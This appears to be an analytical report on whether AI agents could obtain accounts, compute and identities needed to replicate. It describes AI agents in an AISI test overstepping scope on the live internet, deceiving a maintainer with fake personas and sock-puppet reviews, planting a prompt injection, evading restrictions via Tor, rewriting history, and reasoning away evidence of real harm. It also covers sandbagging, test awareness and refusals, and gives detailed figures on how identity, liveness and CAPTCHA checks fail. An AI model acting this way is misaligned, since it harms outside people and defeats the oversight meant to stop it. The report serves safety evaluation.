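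Better image generators came out after the institute ran the KYC tests, and it predicted that later models would score substantially higher on this task. The prediction is plausible because the visible weakness was in the images, which an agent can improve by calling a better image generator, even if its planning stays the same.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the top scores were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for replicating onto new machines and 70% for persisting there. The institute does not name the models.

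These percentages are averages over repeated attempts, normally ten per task, so they are a stricter measure than pass@10. They can't be combined into a chance of replicating, for example by multiplying the four to get about 22%, because the top scores may belong to different models and each is an average over simplified tasks that the agent never had to perform in sequence. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions.

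The report lists KYC among the skills RepliBench covers but gives no separate score for it. The 84% for obtaining computing power doesn't show how well models handle KYC, because a model could score that well while failing one task in seven every time. *Updates on AISI's work*, the index of the AI Security Institute's blog, lists no further post about RepliBench up to late October 2026, so the institute has not shown publicly whether its forecast came true. The complete failure describes models from before spring 2025, and current models may not fail in the same way.

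Models scored highest at obtaining computing power, which is also the area where outside companies have the most control over a real agent. Models may be better at using websites than at managing networks of servers. But this is also where a simulation is likely to be most lenient, because a simulated company has no fraud department and no losses to avoid. The scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

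### What ten attempts can hide

A pass@10 above 50% sounds like competence, but an agent can reach it while failing almost every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten is:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

An agent that succeeds on 7% of attempts (*p* = 7%) has a 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, chance of failing all ten. Its pass@10 is therefore about 52%, which is above the threshold.

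Whether pass@10 is too generous depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Anthropic recommends pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, when one success is enough. For products that have to work every time, it recommends the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. At 7% per attempt, the chance of ten successes in a row is almost zero. An agent looking for its first cloud account needs only one success, so pass@10 is the more relevant measure, provided the agent really gets ten separate attempts.

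A good test starts every attempt in a clean environment, so that nothing left over from one affects the next. A real company tries to link new applications to earlier ones. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's guidance on identity checks for federal online services, recommends several ways to do this. They include device fingerprinting, velocity checks, which look for unusual numbers or patterns of applications over a period, and searching records of earlier fraud for the applicant, their details and their device. These recommendations show how one failed application can make the next less likely to succeed, but they are meant for identity services used by government and don't show what a cheap server company does.

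Suppose each attempt has a 7% chance of success until a failure exposes a device, card or identity that the agent needs for every later attempt. If no failure does this, the agent has a 52% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If one failure in five does, the chance falls to about 26%. If half do, it falls to 13%, and nearly all of that comes from the first few attempts. The exposure rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones for AI agents, but even a moderate rate removes most of the benefit of repeated attempts.

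Real attempts can also help one another, because an agent that remembers a mistake can correct it. In a test that starts afresh each time, the agent loses that memory. Identity services try to limit this sort of learning, and the NIST guidelines require them to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. An agent can also apply to a company that shares no data with the last one, which makes the attempts closer to independent.

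A small number of attempts can also understate a model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures alone would not rule out an agent that succeeds occasionally. The KYC result is stronger evidence than that because several models failed and their cards were visibly poor.

### What the simulated companies leave out

RepliBench's sign-up and KYC tasks end when the form or the pictures are accepted, but much of a real company's defence works in the background or begins later. This makes the test easier than reality. Other differences, shown in the table, make it harder.

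| Difference from real conditions | What it could change for a real agent | Likely bias in the result |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud scoring of the connection, device or card | A company may refuse an application with every field filled in correctly | Overstates success |
| No linked-account detection | One failure or ban may ruin later attempts | Overstates success, especially over ten attempts |
| No later review or bans | An account may close before the agent has used it much | Overstates what a successful sign-up is worth |
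| Email and text messages supplied by the simulation | The agent must first get an address and a number | Overstates success |
| No choice among many companies | The agent could look for one with weaker checks | Understates success |
| No human accomplice | A person could supply a genuine face, document and card | Understates success |

Fraud scoring probably makes the largest difference at sign-up. An agent may copy every verification code correctly and still be refused because its IP address has a bad reputation. The NIST guidelines require identity services to check remote connections for signs like this, and recommend checking how long a phone or email account has existed. An email address created that morning would look suspicious even if the agent obtained it legitimately, but the simulation doesn't penalize the agent for using a new one.

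The most important omission from RepliBench's KYC task may be a check against official records. The guidelines require a service to check an applicant's core details with the document's issuer or another credible source. An invented person has no record at the licensing office, so even a perfect picture of a card would fail that check. A higher score on the task would show that models had become better at making pictures, but would be little evidence that they could get past services that consult such records.

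RepliBench's sign-up score leaves out later review, so an account that survives for a year and one that is closed after an hour both count as one success. This limits what can be concluded from the score. RepliBench's persistence tasks test whether an agent can keep control of machines, for example by building a command system for a network. They don't cover a cloud provider closing the account, which would take the machines away however well the agent managed them.

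The AI Security Institute acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told to.

RepliBench may also underestimate what agents can do, because testers limit how much computing each agent can use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, measured the effect of raising that limit. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. However, an agent paying its own bills might not be able to afford such a budget.

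Extra computing power probably helps less with identity checks than with installing software. The institute found the clearest gains where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code, and little gain where feedback was weak. An agent can test whether a server it has installed responds. It can also look at a false identity card it has made, but it doesn't know the checker's threshold for accepting the card and may not learn why it was refused.

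### Models that refused, gave up or noticed the test

Some failures in RepliBench are not evidence of inability, because the model did not try. The UK AI Security Institute saw some models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, and others skip important steps that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to continue. Others handed in incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to.

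The AI Security Institute gives no rates for this behaviour in RepliBench, but it measured something similar in a later study of cybersecurity tasks, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The study examined 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in some form that the task was impossible with the information provided.

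Rates like these can noticeably distort pass@10. Suppose a model succeeds in 7% of all attempts, but its provider blocks 30% of them at the start. The model then succeeds in 10% of its unblocked attempts. Ten unblocked attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with the measured 52%. A model that always refuses scores zero regardless of its ability.

Safety-trained models are likely to refuse to forge an identity card, so refusals may have lowered the KYC scores. But refusals can't explain the whole result, because the published identity cards show that some models tried and did badly.

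The problem persists with newer models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, frequently refused to take part. The study covers a different subject, but it is similarly hard to tell from the scores whether a model was unwilling or unable to do a task.

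The effect of a model noticing the simulation is harder to correct for because it can push the result either way. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave better and decline to forge the card. But *models may behave worse when eval aware* analyzed reasoning by Google's Gemini and found that the model took more unethical actions when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation with no real consequences. Such a model might forge a card for an imaginary bank but refuse to forge one for a real bank. The test would then exaggerate the model's willingness to forge cards, though it would still measure its skill at doing so.

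Capable agents may recognise a test even in a better sandbox. In an experiment reported in April 2026, the AI Security Institute placed an agent in a sandbox, and the agent inferred that it was being evaluated from how it had been deployed and its knowledge of the institute's work. A model that recognises a test could in principle deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although a few models had noticed the evaluation and acted differently. It cautions that its monitor could miss sandbagging that a model does not write down.

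Some successes also need checking, because an agent might exploit a flaw in the simulated sign-up page that no real provider shares. A grader that tests only whether an account was opened would record a success, so a tester would have to read the transcript to tell whether the agent had passed the check or broken the simulation. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

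## Can today's agents get through real sign-up pages, and what happens when they are banned?

RepliBench's agents applied to imitation companies. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking skill went onto the live internet and opened real accounts under false names, although nobody had asked them to. They got past most of the CAPTCHAs they are known to have encountered. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, suspended one agent's account, and the agent appealed.

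These checks were light, since a free GitHub account requires an email address but no payment card or identity document. The incident is therefore useful evidence of how CAPTCHAs and bans affect a capable agent, but not of whether it could pass the checks at a bank or cloud provider.

### A hacking test with internet access

The 122 runs in AISI's *Incident Report* used seven models and were part of a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained attack by a Mythos 5 agent.

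Mythos 5 went outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their combined runs, about nine each. That is weak evidence that any one of them goes out of scope less often than Mythos 5, since a model that did so at the same rate would still have a 12% chance of staying within scope for nine runs.

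AISI deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the agent wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents had the instructions they needed and still went outside the scope.

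Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. This is a fair criticism of the test, and AISI says the public cannot get these models in the configurations it used. Mythos 5 is available only through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But a rogue agent would also have internet access, and if it ran on openly published weights, no developer could impose a filter on it, so AISI's set-up is closer to that case than ordinary commercial use is.

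### Thirty-four hours on one project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Willison reproduces an outline of it from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for keywords related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the test. It decided on a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that the target will choose to install. The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) that it presented as a fix for a crash. The change could take effect only if someone who controlled the project accepted it.

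The agent then tried several ways of getting the change accepted. It posted a bug report containing a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant for any AI coding assistant that read it. According to TechSpot, it signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. It also sent five file transfers and emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. Some of the emails carried malicious downloads, which SC Media reports were meant to capture GitHub credentials so that the agent could accept the change itself.

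A suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to it. When someone warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, the agent denied it. Posing as a different person on a second GitHub account, the agent then claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Its summarised reasoning shows that it planned to delay this comment by a few minutes so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

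The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent rewrote the recorded history of its code changes. The agent also considered adopting a new identity. Anthropic later judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

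A weak sign-up check matters even when each account can do very little. Neither account could change the project's code, but with the second one, the agent could appear to be both an author and an independent reviewer. The maintainer could not tell from GitHub's sign-up process that the same agent controlled both accounts.

### The sign-up checks, service by service

WorkOS, which sells login software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, describes how several sign-up checks performed. The table combines WorkOS's description with the suspension that SC Media reported.

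| Service | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | CAPTCHA at sign-up | Did not stop the agent: a later attempt triggered no CAPTCHA |
| A free DNS service, which connects web names to machines | Audio CAPTCHA | Failed: an agent passed it and registered a domain |
| Sign-up pages that GPT-5.6 Sol visited | Audio and image CAPTCHAs | Failed four times |
| PyPI, the public store of software packages for the Python language | CAPTCHA | Held, on a single attempt |
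| GitHub | Suspension of an open account | Took effect, and the agent appealed |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved both sound and picture puzzles itself, without the hired worker that GPT-4 had needed in 2023.

The agent got through GitHub's sign-up page without solving a puzzle. GitHub showed a CAPTCHA on one connection but not on another, probably because the second looked less suspicious. A CAPTCHA used this way can only be as effective as the risk assessment that decides when to show it. An agent's score on CAPTCHA puzzles would therefore be a poor guide to whether it can open an account, because a website may refuse an agent that answers correctly or admit one without showing it a puzzle.

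The single success on PyPI deserves little weight, and these results don't give a general success rate for CAPTCHAs. AISI was looking for actions outside the test's scope, so its list might not include an agent that met a CAPTCHA and gave up. The 19 actions also don't equal 19 defeated checks. AISI evidently didn't count each solved CAPTCHA as a separate action, since it attributes only two actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved four sign-up CAPTCHAs.

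The agents also had resources that a rogue agent would have to find for itself. They ran on AISI's computers and AISI paid for the models, so an agent could spend more than a day on one project without earning anything. No agent is reported to have rented a server with its own money or passed a KYC check. The incident therefore raises the estimate of *a*, the probability of obtaining the accounts a task needs, mainly for tasks that need only free accounts.

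### Suspended, then appealed

One agent created several malicious repositories, or code collections, on GitHub, and GitHub suspended its account. The agent appealed, and according to WorkOS, it wrote the appeal as though it were a person.

The agent could appeal because the suspension had taken away only one tool, its GitHub account, and its program was still running on AISI's machines. A ban by an agent's host would leave it unable to act.

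Writing an appeal takes a person some effort, but a language model can produce a polite, plausible one in seconds, and the company's staff still have to investigate it. An appeals process that relies mostly on the customer's written explanation is therefore a weak check on an agent. It is stronger if staff compare the explanation with records the agent cannot change, such as the code it uploaded.

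In the main attack, the agent's first account was still posting after a member of the public had accused it of spreading malware, which gives a rough idea of how slowly a ban can come. AISI later notified GitHub, which confirmed that agents had violated its terms. The two then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind, so some of it had survived GitHub's own monitoring.

### Accounts left for other agents

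Agents in other runs could sometimes use existing accounts instead of opening their own. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and tools. AISI reports that later agents found and used this material. In the main attack, the agent also left a message falsely telling the next AI agent that the maintainers had approved its change. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a GitHub account that another agent had created, according to TechSpot.

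If five agents share one account, they need only one successful sign-up, and a website that counts accounts will undercount its automated users. The website might still detect that the account is connecting from several places or behaving inconsistently.

Sharing an account also has a drawback for the agents, because one suspension takes it away from all of them. In July, the agents left their instructions in public, so GitHub's staff could read them too. Nothing in AISI's description suggests that the agents had planned this together. They were separate attempts at the same test, and some happened to search the same website.

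### How the attack ended

The attack failed because a maintainer refused the malicious change. The outsider who tested the code had sensibly opened it in an isolated environment. The agent had already passed GitHub's sign-up check and got around the other restrictions it met, so stopping the attack depended on people reading code in a public project. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

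AISI discovered the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its network monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and had shut down every run within an hour, though WorkOS says the main run had already finished. iTnews reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

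The shutdown was fast more because AISI owned the agents' computers than because of anything the deceived companies did. AISI could read the agents' transcripts and switch off their machines, while GitHub could see only what each account did on its website. If a rogue agent rented its machines, the cloud provider could also switch them off, but it would normally have no transcripts to read and would first have to link a customer's traffic to an attack elsewhere.

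### Obstacle or instruction to stop?

The July agents mostly behaved as if a refusal had closed one route and left the others open, whereas a person who is suspended usually understands that the company wants them to stop. One agent tried another connection after a CAPTCHA, one appealed after a suspension, and after the public malware warning, the agent created the appearance of a second opinion. AISI attributes this behaviour to Mythos 5's persistence in trying to finish its task.

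One possible excuse is that the agents thought everyone they were deceiving was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas", and a simulated network could plausibly include simulated people. AISI called the evidence mixed in August, then tested the excuse in an October follow-up by replaying the attack with better information.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious change. Agents on long tasks regularly summarize their history because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. A model continued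 from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses of websites and people.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers questioned it separately, about four of the statements in the summary were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. Mythos 5 could therefore reach the right conclusion when asked, but it did not act on that conclusion while pursuing the task.

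A direct prohibition had more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The prohibition also appeared in the agent's summary of its own work. An operator would normally put it in the original instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

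This contrast suggests that an agent's response to a refusal depends on who issues it. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a prohibition that it could read as part of its task, but the real agents did not treat a website's refusal as equally binding. A rogue agent has no operator to pass the website's objection on as an order. Unless its training has taught it to respect outsiders' refusals, the website can stop it only by actually blocking it.

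The agent's own explanations also support this. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of responses in their catalogue, was that the maintainer must be a planted AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another, at 26%, was that the test's designers must have intended the route through the maintainer because other ways into the target network looked blocked.

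By that argument, every failed attempt is a reason to push harder at whatever is left. It also assumes its own conclusion, that the designers meant the agent to go through the maintainer at all. All the invalid arguments favoured carrying on with the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not have access to the details of Anthropic's training.

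Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for three models, all from Anthropic.

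### Models that stop because they are stuck

The replays began after the agent had its GitHub account, so they can't show how a model reacts to a sign-up check. A second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues is more useful for that. They wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting with notes on earlier failed attempts, and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the models' reasoning to find out why the other attempts had stopped.

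| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
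| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly judged that the attack was wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly judged that the attack would not work. In the replays, which gave GPT-5.5 a working account and a half-finished attack, it often carried on. Obstacles such as sign-up checks may therefore be helping to hold back a model like GPT-5.5, and would do less as models became more capable. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and a model may be more likely to continue someone else's attack than to start one.

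In one simulated run, Mythos 5 failed to get an email account and then noted "GitHub account path captcha-dead". The CAPTCHA had blocked it, so it gave up on contributing code to the project, though the plan might revive if the project published a new release. The agent was still watching for a way round the CAPTCHA.

Claude Opus 5 simulated the websites in that run, including the CAPTCHA, and wrote that the CAPTCHA blocked the agent. The experiment can show how an agent responds to a refusal, but not how often a real website would refuse it. The simulated websites may well have been stricter than GitHub was in July.

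The 60% also does not estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in ordinary use, because the notes on failed attempts created the kind of difficulty that AISI believes encourages rule-breaking. In the July runs, Mythos 5 went outside the scope 21% of the time. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. It had already created a fake identity in 27% of those runs.

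### Have newer models learned to take no for an answer?

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better in these simulations. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often.

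AISI therefore isn't confident that training caused the improvement. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The size of the improvement is also uncertain. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic's simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The rate for Mythos 5.1 is still about a hundred times the rate in AISI's challenges, but the two organisations were probably counting different things in different scenarios. In AISI's replays, too, Mythos 5.1 often continued an attack that was already under way.

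OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulations with its cyber classifiers off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and that it created fake identities. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described the responses from its tools as fabricated, so it might have been more careful with a real website. The July agents are a reason not to count on that, since Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated while it was deceiving a real maintainer.

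## How well do identity and payment checks hold against forged, borrowed or bought identities?

The accounts that agents opened in July 2026 required neither a passport nor a payment card. Nobody has published a test of an AI agent applying to a real bank. The models tested in RepliBench failed its KYC task completely, but those tests date from before spring 2025, when image generators were weaker. The best evidence of what identity and payment checks stop therefore comes from attempts by human fraudsters and by testers imitating them.

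Checks that rely on a picture of a document are weak. A live face, a passport's chip or a record in an official database is harder to fake, but checking these does little to prevent misuse when a real person has lent or sold their identity.

### Where the comparison with human fraud fails

A human fraudster can sit in front of a camera, hold a stolen passport to a phone or collect a bank card from a letterbox. An agent has no body and can do none of these things without help, so human fraudsters' success rates against live checks probably overstate what an agent could manage alone.

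Fraudsters also go to prison, which presumably discourages many people from trying. An agent cannot be imprisoned, and each further application costs it little.

A thief and a self-replicating agent also need accounts for different lengths of time. A thief may need a bank account for only an afternoon, to receive a victim's money and send it on. A self-replicating agent has to pay for its computers every month. A bank that takes three weeks to discover a false identity may well stop the agent, though it would be too late to stop the thief.

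Court records have a bias of their own, since they cover only the fraudsters who were caught.

### Pictures of documents

In the simplest remote identity check, the customer submits a scan or photograph of a document. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept these images, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, a February 2026 announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. OnlyFake was a website that sold images of false passports and driving licences, and its customers generated at least 10,000 of them between about 2021 and 2024. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of document forgery and its detection, puts the price at roughly $15 each. Prosecutors said the images let people get round know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but did not say how many of them worked.

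Researchers disagree about how good AI-generated identity documents are. Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on a kind of synthetic identity card the models had not seen, and even the strongest accepted more than 25% of the fakes at strict settings. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several families of image generators and concluded that they imitate a document's surface but not its structure or forensic details, so the danger may be overestimated.

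Both findings can be true, because a forgery that would fail in a laboratory within seconds may still pass as a photograph. An examiner with the card in hand can feel raised print, test the material and look for inks that show up under ultraviolet light. A phone picture allows none of these checks and adds blur and compression.

Commercial checkers also miss physical fakes. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document-checking systems on genuine cards from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied through its investigators' laboratory. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another accepted over 10% of the fakes but fewer than 3%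 of the genuine documents.

The best system did far better. Its maker, Microblink, says it accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. A company can evidently buy a good document check, but an applicant can't easily tell which companies have. DHS is not reported to have included AI-generated cards, so these rates measure how well the systems detect conventional forgeries.

### The selfie and the live face

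A selfie ties the identity document to a face, but it does little good if the applicant can alter the picture. ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, asked applicants for a photo ID and a selfie, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). One man opened accounts there with other people's identity documents and doctored images of his own face. An Amsterdam court sentenced him to two and a half years in June 2026, by which time reports put the number of accounts at 47. He had been opening them for months, and some were used in scams in which callers posed as bank staff, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026).

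Ordinary errors by face-matching software were probably not to blame. DHS tested 16 systems that compare a selfie with a document's portrait, and ten met all its minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The median system's error rate was 11 times higher when impostors resembled their victims demographically. Even so, Shufti, one of the better vendors, reports only 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%. These tests used people's real faces, but if someone blends their own features with the victim's, the software may correctly report that the two pictures match.

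*Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 report from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes the same tactic elsewhere. According to the report, criminals in one country merged details of victims and suspects into "hybrid" identities, which they used to open bank accounts and defeat face recognition.

Liveness checks are meant to catch altered faces, but their quality varies greatly. DHS tested 18 systems against spoofs, such as a mask or a printed photograph held up to the camera. The table shows the results, taken from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, alongside those of the two other DHS tests.

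| What the system checks | Systems tested | Systems that kept wrongful acceptances within the DHS limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | 7 | 2 |
| Selfie against document portrait | 16 | 7 (against demographically similar impostors) |
| Liveness | 18 | 4 |

One liveness system stopped every spoof but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Another accepted 1.7% of spoofs and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. It took about two seconds and required no action from the user. In an earlier round of testing, the median system missed 2% of attacks that used screens and printouts, while the worst missed 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

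An AI agent can't hold a mask up to a camera, so it would have to supply synthetic video. The international standard for testing liveness systems doesn't cover video that replaces the camera's picture, so scores against masks and printouts are weak evidence of how well a system resists this kind of attack. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly. The study's prototype prompted people to hold still and then make a random series of movements, while it checked the image for flaws. In 72 of 108 sessions, software replaced the participant's face with someone else's in real time.

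The prototype accepted two of the 72 false faces (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones (11.1%). The movements made false faces easier to detect. The underlying detector ranked a random false face as more suspicious than a random genuine one 88% of the time while people held still, and 99% of the time during the movements. Each instruction also took about a second longer to complete with a false face, because generating the picture takes time.

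This is encouraging for banks, but the study had only six volunteers and two face-swapping programs, and the true acceptance rate for these attacks could plausibly be as high as 10%. In every attack, a real person also heard the instruction and moved. An agent working alone would have to generate the movements as well as the face, and the study doesn't show whether that would be easier or harder to detect.

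Rejecting one honest customer in nine would do most banks serious harm, which limits how strict their checks can be. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) says that Ping An, one of the banks testing deepfake detection under the Hong Kong regulator's supervision, reported an accuracy above 96%. Suppose a detector misjudges 4% of real faces and 4% of fakes, and that ten of every 10,000 applicants are fake. It will catch nine or ten of the fakes and flag about 400 honest people. Someone has to review those 400, and a bank that finds this too expensive will make the detector less strict.

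India's Ministry of Home Affairs warned that deepfakes can defeat face recognition, liveness checks and video identity checks, according to *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (IANS, 2026). The warning shows official concern about such attacks but includes no success rate.

An agent looking for one bank account needs only one bank with weak checks, so differences between companies matter more to it than the average. If the errors were independent, a forger would pass both Microblink's document checker and the liveness system that accepted 1.7% of spoofs about once in 6,700 attempts. The forger would pass both the document checker that accepted 13.8% of fakes and the liveness system that missed 88% of screens and printouts about once in eight attempts. These figures come from different tests with different kinds of fake, so they only illustrate the range.

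### Passport chips and official records

Most modern passports contain a chip that holds the owner's details and portrait, with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone can read the chip at close range, and software can check the signature against that country's published key. Nobody can produce a valid signature for an invented person without the country's secret key, so a better image generator doesn't help a forger pass this check.

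To pass a chip check, an applicant therefore needs a real passport and someone to hold it against a phone. Das and colleagues list chips as resistant to visual forgery, but note that a relayed connection to a genuine chip can deceive a chip reader and that many remote sign-ups cannot use chips. A bank that insisted on a chip would lose applicants who have an older document or an unsuitable phone.

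Checking a name and birth date against official records also catches invented identities, but it does much less against stolen ones, because they match real records. Stolen details are plentiful. A defendant who pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit identity theft, in a case about laundering at least $67 million, had data from thousands of US residents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Vietnamese National Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Commit Identity Theft*.

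Criminals also combine AI-generated images with stolen or invented personal details to create synthetic identities, according to a FinCEN (2024) alert to banks. Some opened accounts with these identities and used them to launder the proceeds of other frauds. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they reviewed application documents they had already accepted, for instance by finding the customer's portrait in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Much of the protection therefore comes from repeat reviews rather than the initial check.

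A record check and a live face check are strongest together. The face check catches someone using a stolen identity that has a real record, and the record check catches an invented identity presented with a matching face. Only the real owner, or someone who can convincingly imitate the owner on camera, can pass both.

### The price of a phone-verified account

Many websites require only a code sent to a phone, and vendors in a well-organised market will receive that code for a fee. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these fees for more than 500 online platforms in every country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

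| Country where the phone number is registered | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. A Japanese number costs about 19 times as much as an American one, so identity checks at phone companies raise the price of a false account online. But most websites accept numbers from many countries, so a buyer can choose a number from a cheaper country. Prices also differ by platform, from about $0.08 for Meta or Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

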